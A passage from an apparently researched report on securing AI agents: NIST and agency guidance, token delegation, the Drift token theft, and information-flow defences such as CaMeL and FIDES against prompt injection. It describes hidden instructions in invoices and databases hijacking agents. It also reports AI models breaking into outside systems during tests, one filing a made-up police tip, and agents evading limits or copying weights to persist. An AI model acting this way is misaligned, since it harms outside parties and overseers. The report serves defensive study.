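| Delegation | Each request identifies both Maria and the agent, and the gateway checks what each may do | The agent could read a supplier contract for Maria that she has no right to see |
| Least privilege | The agent's role leaves out changes to bank details | Maria may edit supplier records, so a check on her authority alone would let the attack through |
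| Policy separation | The policy sits in a system that the agent can't write to | An injected instruction could lead the agent to widen its own permissions |
| Deterministic decisions | Ordinary software applies the policy to each request | An attacker could reword the request until a model approved it |

NIST's tenet on deterministic decisions is close to the view that checks should sit outside the model. A deterministic check can still give a different decision later if the records it uses change. Suppose the gateway allows a payment at 9:00, someone edits the supplier's bank account at 9:05, and the agent proposes the same payment again at 9:20. The gateway can refuse the second payment because the supplier's record has changed, even though the request and the policy have not. A risk limit can also work this way, as long as the risk estimate comes from protected records and not from a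 model that has read the invoice.

Biometric Update's account leaves open whether to use roles or other rules. Both the invoice assistant role and the 30-day attribute rule would fit it, as long as ordinary software applied them to trustworthy information.

### Practices for incidents in training and testing

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten incident practices that deal with agents exceeding their limits without any attacker. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. NIST's contribution came from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name of CAISI. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

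The advice on preparation includes several access controls. Developers should use least privilege, run each test on machines used only once, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed addresses. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and look for ways it could keep running or regain access later, such as by copying the model's weights. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which is a sensible assumption after the OpenAI case.

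Developers should also assess the risks before each training run or test, and start only when their leaders are satisfied. As in SP 800-53, the assessment comes before the agent acts and doesn't apply to individual requests.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If the invoice agent gets around the payment gateway and sends money when Maria asked only for a list of unpaid invoices, that could be a control incident. The agencies give unauthorized financial transactions as an example, according to National Law Review. If the agent sends the money because an attacker hid an instruction in an invoice, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the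 definition.

In the December 2026 TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion. There is a reasonable case for it, though. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, while in a control incident the agent is the source of the trouble. Developers need to study the two separately if they want to know how often agents misbehave unprompted. The fraudulent payment caused by prompt injection would still be a security incident, and NIST has other guidance on those.

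But nobody knows the cause when the alarm goes off. It may take days to find the hidden line in the invoice, or to establish that there wasn't one. In both cases, therefore, the company should first revoke the agent's access, stop pending payments and preserve the logs, and it can classify the incident later.

The practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. The Mitiga executive also complains in TechRadar that they omit the identity layer, meaning the records of which tokens and accounts the agent used. Those records are valuable because the receiving system writes them, not the agent. They also have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. One Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, so an organisation that kept its logs for only 30 days would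 have had no record of it left to examine.

By the executive's count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy agents, but the practices offer little help to a company whose systems someone else's agent has entered. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap is real.

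### Related documents from NIST and other agencies

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure agent systems, a broader question than identity. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* grew out of one response. In another, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that users and agents expect identity systems to give fine-grained answers about access, but many systems in use can't yet do so. This limits standards like Rich Authorization Requests, which help only if the service receiving the request supports them.

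Two other NIST documents are Internal Reports. The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and IR 8621 is a workshop report. Neither requires agencies to use a particular form of access control for their AI agents.

CISA, the NSA and partner agencies published their own guidance on agentic AI in May 2026. National Law Review overlooks this guidance when it calls the October practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control company Permit.io, appears to describe the May document. Joint guidance of this kind is advice and doesn't bind agencies, despite the word "Requires" in that title.

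According to Permit.io, the advisory puts particular emphasis on agents that start other agents. Authority can then pass along a chain that nobody sees in full, and if each system keeps only part of the log, investigators may be unable to tell which decision caused the harm. In its concept paper, NIST also asks how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf. The May guidance mainly warns about what can go wrong, while the NCCoE project is intended to build and test a solution.

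### Adaptive authorization without RAdAC

RAdAC does not appear in the concept paper, the August post, Biometric Update's account of the design tenets or National Law Review's account of the incident practices. NIST has asked for authorization that can adapt, which is a broader idea than RAdAC. Access can adapt when a task ends, a new tool appears or someone changes a record, without software estimating the probability of harm or weighing it against operational need.

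NGAC shows how this can work. It represents users, resources and their attributes as points in a graph. In simplified form, user $u$ may carry out operation $o$ on resource $x$ if

$$u\rightarrow^{*}A,\qquad x\rightarrow^{*}B,\qquad o\in \mathrm{ops}(A,B)$$

Here $\rightarrow^{*}$ means that links in the graph lead from one point to another, and $\mathrm{ops}(A,B)$ is the set of operations that any member of group $A$ may carry out on any member of group $B$. The company could place the agent in "invoice assistants" and most suppliers in "settled suppliers", and allow invoice assistants to prepare payments to settled suppliers.

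An event can then change the graph. When someone edits a supplier's bank account, the software immediately removes that supplier from "settled suppliers" for 30 days, and the agent can no longer prepare payments to it. The software does this because an administrator decided in advance that a changed account calls for caution, not because anyone has calculated a risk.

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues comes closest to RAdAC when it proposes tracking the origin of prompts and data to support decisions about risk, but it doesn't propose a risk score or a way to override a refusal when the need is urgent. According to Biometric Update, organisations should apply the tenets in proportion to the risk of the agent's transactions, its surroundings, and the data, tools and skills it can use. A company might therefore require human approval for all bank changes because they are risky as a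 class, without scoring each one.

The evidence supports this cautious choice for now. Event-driven rules don't need data on rare losses, and RATION's results suggest that fairly ordinary rules fitted to the task can provide most of the protection. But someone has to think of each event beforehand. If fraudsters start sending invoices for real orders that have already been paid, a rule about changed bank accounts won't apply.

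### The pace of the work

David Soto, the security chief of Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He wants agencies to amend existing policies and explain what each one means when an agent does the work. The overlays are supposed to do much the same for SP 800-53, but the volume on agents has no public draft.

Galluzzo explained the delay on identity by telling the conference audience that standards are normally much more mature before the NCCoE starts this kind of project, which is why it asked for so much feedback first. NIST argues in the August post that companies needn't wait, since they can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens with existing standards.

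This is a good defence of the identity project, because a practice guide built on unfinished protocols could soon be out of date. It justifies the pace of the overlays less well, because SP 800-53 already contains the controls. A first draft could at least suggest which ones to add for agents and how quickly to revoke an agent's access. Agencies could then correct NIST's choices from experience, whereas each agency now has to make those choices on its own.

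### Reach and conduct

Some readers of the August post doubt that better identity and authorization will be enough. One commented that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access, and hoped that NIST was working on this problem separately. Another pointed out that an agent can switch tools, hand work to another agent or find a new path to its goal. The agent may then depart from what the user originally authorized, even if every identity and individual authorization is valid.

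These are only blog comments, but they identify a limit that NIST's proposals do not remove. The tenets would help the company establish that its invoice agent sent an email, was working for Maria and had permission to email suppliers. All three could be true of an email that gave one supplier's prices to another.

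## Does authority stay limited when agents act for others?

The invoice agent works for Maria and may pass part of a job to another agent. Both agents receive authority that came from someone else, and either might use it for the wrong person or purpose.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a story from a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system folder that held the compiler's usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

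Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's request, and couldn't specify which one it was using when it opened a file. His remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants access to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could give it only capabilities they already held.

An agent with broad access of its own has the same weakness. For example, the invoice agent could use its own role to fetch a supplier contract that Maria is not allowed to see.

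The company's check of both roles stops Maria, but it wouldn't stop every stranger. If Maria and the agent could both edit supplier records, a stranger could still exploit that shared permission by hiding an instruction in an invoice. To prevent this, the company would need to limit the agent's authority to the task at hand, as Hardy's capabilities would.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

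The quickest way to let an agent act for someone is to share that person's password or login session, which NIST warned against in August because it blurs who did what. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), some insurers' agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters, and AI assistants at private equity firms use a partner's credentials to search email and files about mergers. These reports come from the foundation's members and don't name the firms. Sharing also makes stolen accounts harder to spot, because security software designed to track one person's habits now records two kinds of behaviour under one name.

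The second way is to give the agent its own account, which the company can limit or close without locking Maria out. This suits work that no particular person requested, such as a nightly check for duplicate invoices. But anyone who can instruct the agent can use every permission in its role. According to Enterprise Security Tech, government agencies warn in joint guidance that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments that still look legitimate in the log.

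Delegation gives the agent a credential that identifies both Maria and the agent, so the payment system can check what each may do. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions also want logs to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

| Method | What the agent can do | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
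| Shared credentials | Everything Maria can do | Maria |
| Its own account | Everything its role permits, whoever asks | The agent |
| Delegation | What both Maria and the agent may do, if the service checks both | Maria and the agent |

Delegation becomes harder when an agent serves several people. South gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the chief can, so it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. A safe rule would let it use only what every member $u$ of the channel $C$ may see:

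$$P_{\text{channel}}=\bigcap_{u\in C}P_u$$

No widely used protocol supports this, and one new member with few permissions could leave the agent with almost nothing to say.

### The parts of a delegated token

Most proposals for delegation start from OAuth. Maria signs in at the company's authorization server and approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "prepare payments". The server issues a signed access token, and the agent attaches it to each call. A delegated token might contain:

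```
issuer:    company authorization server
subject:   Maria
actor:     invoice agent
audience:  payment system
scope:     prepare payments
expires:   10:00
```

The payment system verifies the signature and checks that the token is current, is meant for it and covers the call.

Token exchange lets the agent trade this token for one that works with a different service. The new token can keep Maria as the subject and list each agent that has handled the task. However, under the standard, the server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one. Services that follow the standard base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. An auditor can therefore see the whole chain, but such a service won't refuse a request because of an agent earlier in it.

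Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to one order and a maximum payment, which makes the token more like one of Hardy's capabilities. The company still has to decide who supplies those details. If the agent chooses the order after reading a poisoned invoice, it could get a valid token for the wrong payment, so Maria or the ordering system should choose the order instead.

A thief can't use a sender-constrained token without the matching private key. In one method, DPoP, the agent signs a short proof for each request, and the service checks that the signing key matches a fingerprint in the token. Another method ties the token to the certificate the agent uses for its encrypted connection.

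The authorization server must also identify the program requesting a token. Under SPIFFE, software in the company's infrastructure inspects a running program and gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity that renews automatically, so the agent needs no stored password. SPIFFE relies on the company controlling the machines, so South doubts that it suits agents that work across organisations.

A Transaction Token is a short-lived, signed record of one request, including who started it and why. When a request goes through several internal services, they pass along this token instead of Maria's original one, which any of them could reuse for something else. NIST hopes this will help narrow authority as agents delegate it.

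The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has finished most of these parts:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 access tokens and scopes | Finished in 2012; a revision, OAuth 2.1, was a draft in October 2025 |
| Token exchange | Finished in 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Finished in 2023 |
| Sender-constrained tokens | Finished: certificates in 2020, DPoP in 2023 |
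| SPIFFE | Published by an open-source project, not an IETF standard |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF draft; NIST described it as developing work in August 2026 |

### A second agent checks a supplier

Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent, the checker, whether a supplier is genuine. The checker needs to read that supplier's record and search a public register of companies.

| Permission | Maria | Invoice agent for Maria | Checker for this task |
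|---|---|---|---|
| Look up supplier records | All | All | One supplier |
| Search the public register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare payments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edit supplier records | Yes | No | No |

Let $P_0$ be Maria's permissions, $R_i$ the role of the $i$th agent in the chain and $T_i$ what its part of the task needs. The authorization server can calculate each agent's permissions as

$$P_i=P_{i-1}\cap R_i\cap T_i$$

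Each set of permissions lies inside the one before it, so no agent in the chain can do anything that Maria can't. To start the check, the invoice agent exchanges its token for one that covers a single supplier and expires at 9:05. The checker can't use that token to edit a bank account, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

The guarantee fails if the checker also has a standing account with access to every supplier record. It could use that account instead of the token and become a confused deputy itself. Uppala's proxy did not prevent this. The supplier database should therefore refuse any request from the checker that lacks a token for a current task.

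Spending limits need different arithmetic. If an agent with a $10,000 limit copies that limit to five other agents, they can spend $50,000 between them. The limits it hands out have to add up to no more than its own:

$$\sum_j b_j\le b_{\text{parent}}$$

Keeping agents within a shared budget requires a shared count of the money they have promised, because an agent could otherwise promise the same money twice. South suggests giving a second agent only a fraction of the first agent's budget.

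The checker's answer is another risk. If a web page causes it to report that a new bank account is genuine, the invoice agent may act on that report with permissions the checker never had. The company should treat the report like any other outside text and take the account number from its own records.

With token exchange, every handover requires a call to the authorization server, which adds delay. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder narrow a token without that call. The issuer uses a secret key $K$ to compute a signature, and each holder can add a restriction $c_i$:

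$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\text{token identifier}),\qquad s_i=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1},c_i)$$

HMAC combines a key with a message in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The checker receives only the latest signature and the list of restrictions. It can add "read only", but it can't remove "this supplier only", because doing so would take the earlier signature. The issuer recomputes the whole chain to verify the token. Biscuits, a newer format, use public-key signatures, so other services can verify them without the issuer's secret key.

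A token is harder to cancel when its holders can narrow it offline, because the issuer may not know who has the copies. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem and suggests limiting how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. If the checker's token allowed 20 lookups, the checker could make at most 20 even if the company cancelled the token late, provided that any further agents share the same count.

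Token exchange can extend access beyond the original token's expiry. Suppose each token lasts an hour from its issue and the server doesn't check for cancellations. If the first agent exchanges its token in the last minute and the second does the same, a chain of three agents could keep working for almost three hours. The server can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it came from.

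### The Drift token theft

Companies use the AI chat agent Drift on their websites and can connect it to customer records in Salesforce. From about 8 to 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens for Drift to export data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group said the thefts potentially affected more than 700 organisations and the attackers searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August. The FBI described the campaign in an alert that September.

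The attackers had valid tokens and didn't have to mislead a model, so better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. One supplier held tokens for hundreds of customers, and each customer's Salesforce account accepted them.

Several measures could have limited the damage:

- **Network restrictions** would probably have helped most. Okta, an identity company, said that the attackers tried a token against its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta sells security products, but the explanation fits how the tokens worked.
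- **Narrow permissions** would have reduced what each token could reach. A chat agent may need to create a sales contact, but it rarely needs to export years of support messages.
- **Sender-constrained tokens** would have stopped a thief who had only the tokens. Salesloft's account was that the attackers got into Drift's own cloud systems, so the private keys would have needed separate, protected storage.
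- **Short-lived access tokens** would have helped little alone. Drift also held refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens, and a thief with a working refresh token can keep renewing access.
- **Monitoring for bulk exports** could have ended the campaign earlier, since it lasted about ten days.

Narrowing permissions at each step of a delegation chain would have helped only to the extent that it narrowed Drift's own tokens. Delegation would have improved the records, but it would not have stopped a thief who held a valid delegated token.

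### What IR 8587 recommends

NIST and CISA published their final guidance on protecting tokens, IR 8587, on 15 September 2026. It recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour and that services reject expired ones. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that following the guidance is voluntary. The OpenID Foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, and its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months.

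Every token should also specify its audience, and a service should reject any token that doesn't. A token for the supplier database would then not work in the payment system. Organisations should never write tokens to logs, which matters for agents because developers often record everything an agent sends and receives.

The guidance emphasises signing keys because anyone who has one can forge a token for any user with any permissions. In one attack, foreign actors used a consumer signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Organisations should replace signing keys at least every 90 days for high-impact systems and every year for others. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*, the final version is less prescriptive about protecting keys than the December 2025 draft and focuses more on results.

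In the draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) directly addressed the refresh-token problem in the Drift case. They recommended that software using refresh tokens also have compromise detection and registered devices or addresses, with revocation and sender constraints where possible. They acknowledged that tokens can't always be revoked everywhere immediately when services check them without contacting the issuer.

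Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that cloud providers have to protect the signing keys, while their customers have to review permissions. Drift's customers couldn't secure its systems, but they could limit what its tokens allowed. IR 8587 covers the tokens that AI agents use but not the wider risks of agents' access. NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines for those risks.

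### Existing standards or a new foundation

In its August post, NIST argues that identity systems for agents should build on OAuth, SPIFFE and other established standards. The OpenID Foundation group largely agrees. South considers OAuth adequate when one company controls all the systems and the user is present, but finds significant gaps when agents work across organisations, run for days or delegate repeatedly.

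The group's 2026 filing attributes many of these problems to how organisations decide whom to trust. If the checker belongs to an outside credit agency, the agency has to know whether to accept tokens from the invoice company's server. Today, staff often exchange keys and maintain lists of approved partners by hand. The group points to OpenID Federation, in which an authority that both sides trust vouches for their servers and keys. A separate specification, an IETF draft as of October 2025, would let the agency exchange the company's token for one of its own that still identifies Maria and the agent.

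SpruceID argues in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM don't fully cover long delegation chains, permissions that move between organisations, or offline checks. It proposes that agents carry signed credentials that grant specific capabilities and trace back to a responsible person or organisation. SpruceID sells technology for such credentials, though it presents them as an addition to existing standards.

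One reader of NIST's post, from the company Hushmesh, goes further and wants a new foundation. He argues that every organisation in a chain adds its own administrators, keys and machines to what the others must trust. If each of five organisations had an independent 2% chance of a serious key theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be $1-0.98^5$, or about 10%. This is a problem for long chains, but signed credentials also depend on issuers, who can lose their keys.

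Within one company, the case for existing standards is strong. Companies that issue four-month tokens or share passwords are ignoring those standards, and a new format wouldn't make them comply. Across organisations, the critics are right that the standards are incomplete, and South concedes much of this. Portable credentials would make handovers easier but could be harder to cancel, so it is unclear whether they would be safer overall.

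SpruceID suggests a useful test, in which NIST would compare OAuth delegation with capability credentials on work that crosses several organisations. Both designs should face the same chains of agents, including a hijacked one, and the test should measure:

- how often the last service allows something that the first user didn't authorize;
- how long a cancelled agent keeps working;
- whether an auditor at the last organisation can identify everyone in the chain;
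- how much setup and delay each design adds.

If OAuth with federation kept permissions narrow and cancelled them quickly across four or five handovers, there would be little reason to replace it. The critics would have a much stronger case if it worked only after staff at each organisation had set up every connection by hand. The project that Booth and colleagues proposed can't settle this at first, because it would start with only the agents that an organisation runs itself.

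## Can permission checks stop harm done with permitted actions?

An agent can stay within its authority and still do harm. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent read a confidential list of supplier prices to spot overcharging. The agent is also allowed to email suppliers. When Maria asks it to question an invoice, it emails the supplier and quotes a rival's lower price. Its role permits both reading the list and sending the email, but together these actions leak part of the list.

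In a second case, a supplier sends a forged invoice for $4,000, an ordinary amount. The amount matches a real order, but the supplier never shipped the goods. The agent's role lets it prepare payments, and the order number and amount pass the payment tool's checks.

A rule that examines one call at a time misses both the leak and the forgery. Software can catch the leak only if it tracks where the words in the email came from, and catching the forgery requires someone who knows whether the goods arrived.

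### Labels that follow the data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes ordinary access control as a gate that allows or denies access to a resource. Information-flow control adds rules on where data may go afterwards, based on labels that follow the data through a task. *SPA* (2026) traces these rules to two older security models, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for trustworthiness. NIST's control AC-4 also covers information flow.

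Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out a version for agents. It works in three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, software attaches two labels. One lists who may read the data. The other marks it as untrusted if an outsider could have written it.
2. When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the strictest labels of its parts.
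3. Before a tool call takes effect, software compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

If $z$ is made from the pieces $x_1$ to $x_n$, the second step is

$$\text{readers}(z)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\text{readers}(x_i),\qquad \text{trusted}(z)=\text{trusted}(x_1)\wedge\dots\wedge\text{trusted}(x_n)$$

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used to write a given sentence, so the cautious approach is to give each output the labels of everything the model read.

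Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the third step. A call with serious consequences may proceed only if both the decision to make it and its inputs come from trusted data. A call that sends information out may proceed only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The second policy stops the price leak. Maria and Daniel may read the price list, while Maria, Daniel and the supplier may read the invoice. Only Maria and Daniel may read an email made from both, so the software blocks it. It does so whether a hidden instruction or a mistake led the agent to include the prices, and even if the model reworded them.

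The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer something about the list. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something confidential.

### Rules over the history of a task

A company could also stop the leak without labelling any data, by looking at the agent's earlier calls. *AgentGuard* supports rules that refer to the history of a session as well as to the current tool, its inputs and its target. In simplified form, the company might write:

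```
deny send_email when
    recipient is outside the company
    and this session has read the price list
```

AgentGuard can also send a call to a model or a person for review. Adding it to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code, much less work than redesigning the agent. Its developers report no measurements of security or task completion, so nobody can yet compare its performance with that of the systems below.

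The rule above blocks harmless emails, such as one to a supplier about a delivery date, once the agent has opened the price list. It could also miss a leak if the agent saved the prices in a note and emailed them in a later session. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called GAAP that addresses the second problem by keeping a record of disclosures across tasks.

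*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a rule that allows every file to be read but blocks an email when both untrusted text and sensitive data have flowed into the agent's context. No attack succeeded in five trials, and the agent completed its harmless task all five times. With only five trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The rule would not block a leak that the agent caused by mistake after reading only trusted files.

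### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 are the usual reference points for full information-flow control. Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It uses two models. The planning model writes a short program from the user's request, before anyone opens outside material. For an invoice, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_mail("newest invoice")
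details = reading_model("Find the order number and amount", invoice)
prepare_payment(details.order_number, details.amount)
```

The model that reads the invoice has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as small functions that take a proposed call and these records and return "allow" or "deny".

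A hidden instruction can change the data, here the amount, but can't add a call, as with the fixed plans that Del Rosario and colleagues proposed. If the program has branches, the invoice may determine which one runs, but every branch was in the plan from the start.

Planning this way is awkward because the model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so developers must describe the exact format of each tool's output in advance. The plan itself can also be unsafe. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which could carry out any instruction it found. With CaMeL's policies switched off, this gave the file's author control of the agent again.

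FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data with stricter labels than the current context, the software stores that data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools.

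The company can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no. That answer is too short to contain a hidden instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the agent act on it. If the agent instead reads the variable itself, its context becomes untrusted, and the software blocks calls that require trusted data.

### Why labels can't recognise a forged invoice

The amounts on forged and genuine invoices all carry the label "untrusted". If the company applies the strict policy to payments, a person must approve each invoice. With 1,000 invoices a month, Daniel would get 1,000 requests, and he couldn't tell from the labels which ones to examine.

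The alternative is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted. For instance, the company could take the amount from its own order and ask the reading model only whether the invoice matches. This would stop an outsider from inflating a payment, but the forged invoice in the example matches its order, so the payment would still go through.

Garby and colleagues found the same problem when testing their own agent, RANDORI. RANDORI's plan may endorse particular data only before the agent has read anything from outside. They ran 1,296 attacks on banking tasks with three models, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. Two succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 on a task where the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

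Without endorsement, the software would have blocked this attack, but also every legitimate request of the same kind. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. They note that CaMeL's developers saw the same attack succeed and treated it as outside CaMeL's scope.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against FIDES, after they excluded three results they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

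| Tasks | Share whose steps depend on what the agent finds | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Task completion fell most under FIDES in banking and Slack, where the next step often depends on something the agent has just read. In banking, it fell from 98.8% to 65.0% before any policy applied, largely because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. The policies then lowered it to 52.5%. The first loss shrinks with a better model. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and no policy checks, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. The second loss comes from calls that the policy forbids, and a better model can avoid it only if the task can be completed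 with permitted calls.

The result of zero for attacks is weaker than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will write.

The drawback of forbidding calls is clearer with CaMeL. Garby and colleagues reran it on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each, with its policies off and on.

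| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, always on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI, always on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

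The policies prevented a handful of attacks that had otherwise succeeded, and roughly halved the number of tasks completed. With so few tasks the margins of error are wide, but the drop appeared with both models. Most of the protection came from planning before reading. Garby and colleagues estimate that in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needs a call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. RANDORI kept far more of its usefulness than CaMeL did with policies on. Endorsement explains only part of the difference, since RANDORI with MiMo-v2.5 still completed 26 of 48 tasks when its plans couldn't endorse data.

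Planning first can itself reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any data policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. In their example, an agent summarised a database of job applicants and pasted the summary into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends outside text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model never reads. In a multi-agent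 version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

### Tests with stronger attackers

These tests used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the defence. The newest models resist many of them on their own. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried, so adding CaMeL could not improve the result. They caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed.

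Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) addressed this in *Language-Based Agent Control* by assuming that the attacker had already compromised the model. Their system, ELBA, makes the agent write its actions as Haskell programs. The compiler can reject forbidden actions before they run, and ELBA then tracks labels while the program runs. In 735 runs on Slack tasks for each of four models, the researchers forced any part of the agent that read an injected instruction to obey it.

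| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

This test is the best evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But it used the benchmark's own attack goals, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by studying the policies for gaps.

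Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can lose a label when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a note to "cheapest supplier" and changes it if a secret price list contains a lower price. If the note stays the same, it isn't labeled secret, even though it reveals that the list contains no lower price.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks that falsify data instead of giving instructions succeeded up to half the time against some defences that stopped nearly all ordinary injections.

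Direct tests with adaptive attackers are still scarce. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary study, leaves CaMeL for future work. The closest result is for *AgentSys* (2026), a related design that isolates outside data from the main agent. When attackers who knew the design refined their text automatically, their success rate rose from 0.78% to 2.06%, compared with 30.66% against an undefended agent. This is encouraging, but the test used only GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

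### Label creep and ways to reduce it

As a task runs, the agent reads more data and its labels become stricter, which engineers call label creep. By mid-morning, the invoice agent might have read the price list, a contract and ten outside emails, and be allowed to write to almost nobody.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in a simulator. How far labels spread depended strongly on the number of agents, the connections between them and the way tools were divided up. A company could therefore limit the spread by giving the price list to a separate agent that never emails suppliers. But no arrangement in the study fully prevented the loss of usefulness, and Gregory and colleagues concluded that systems also need a way to remove labels.

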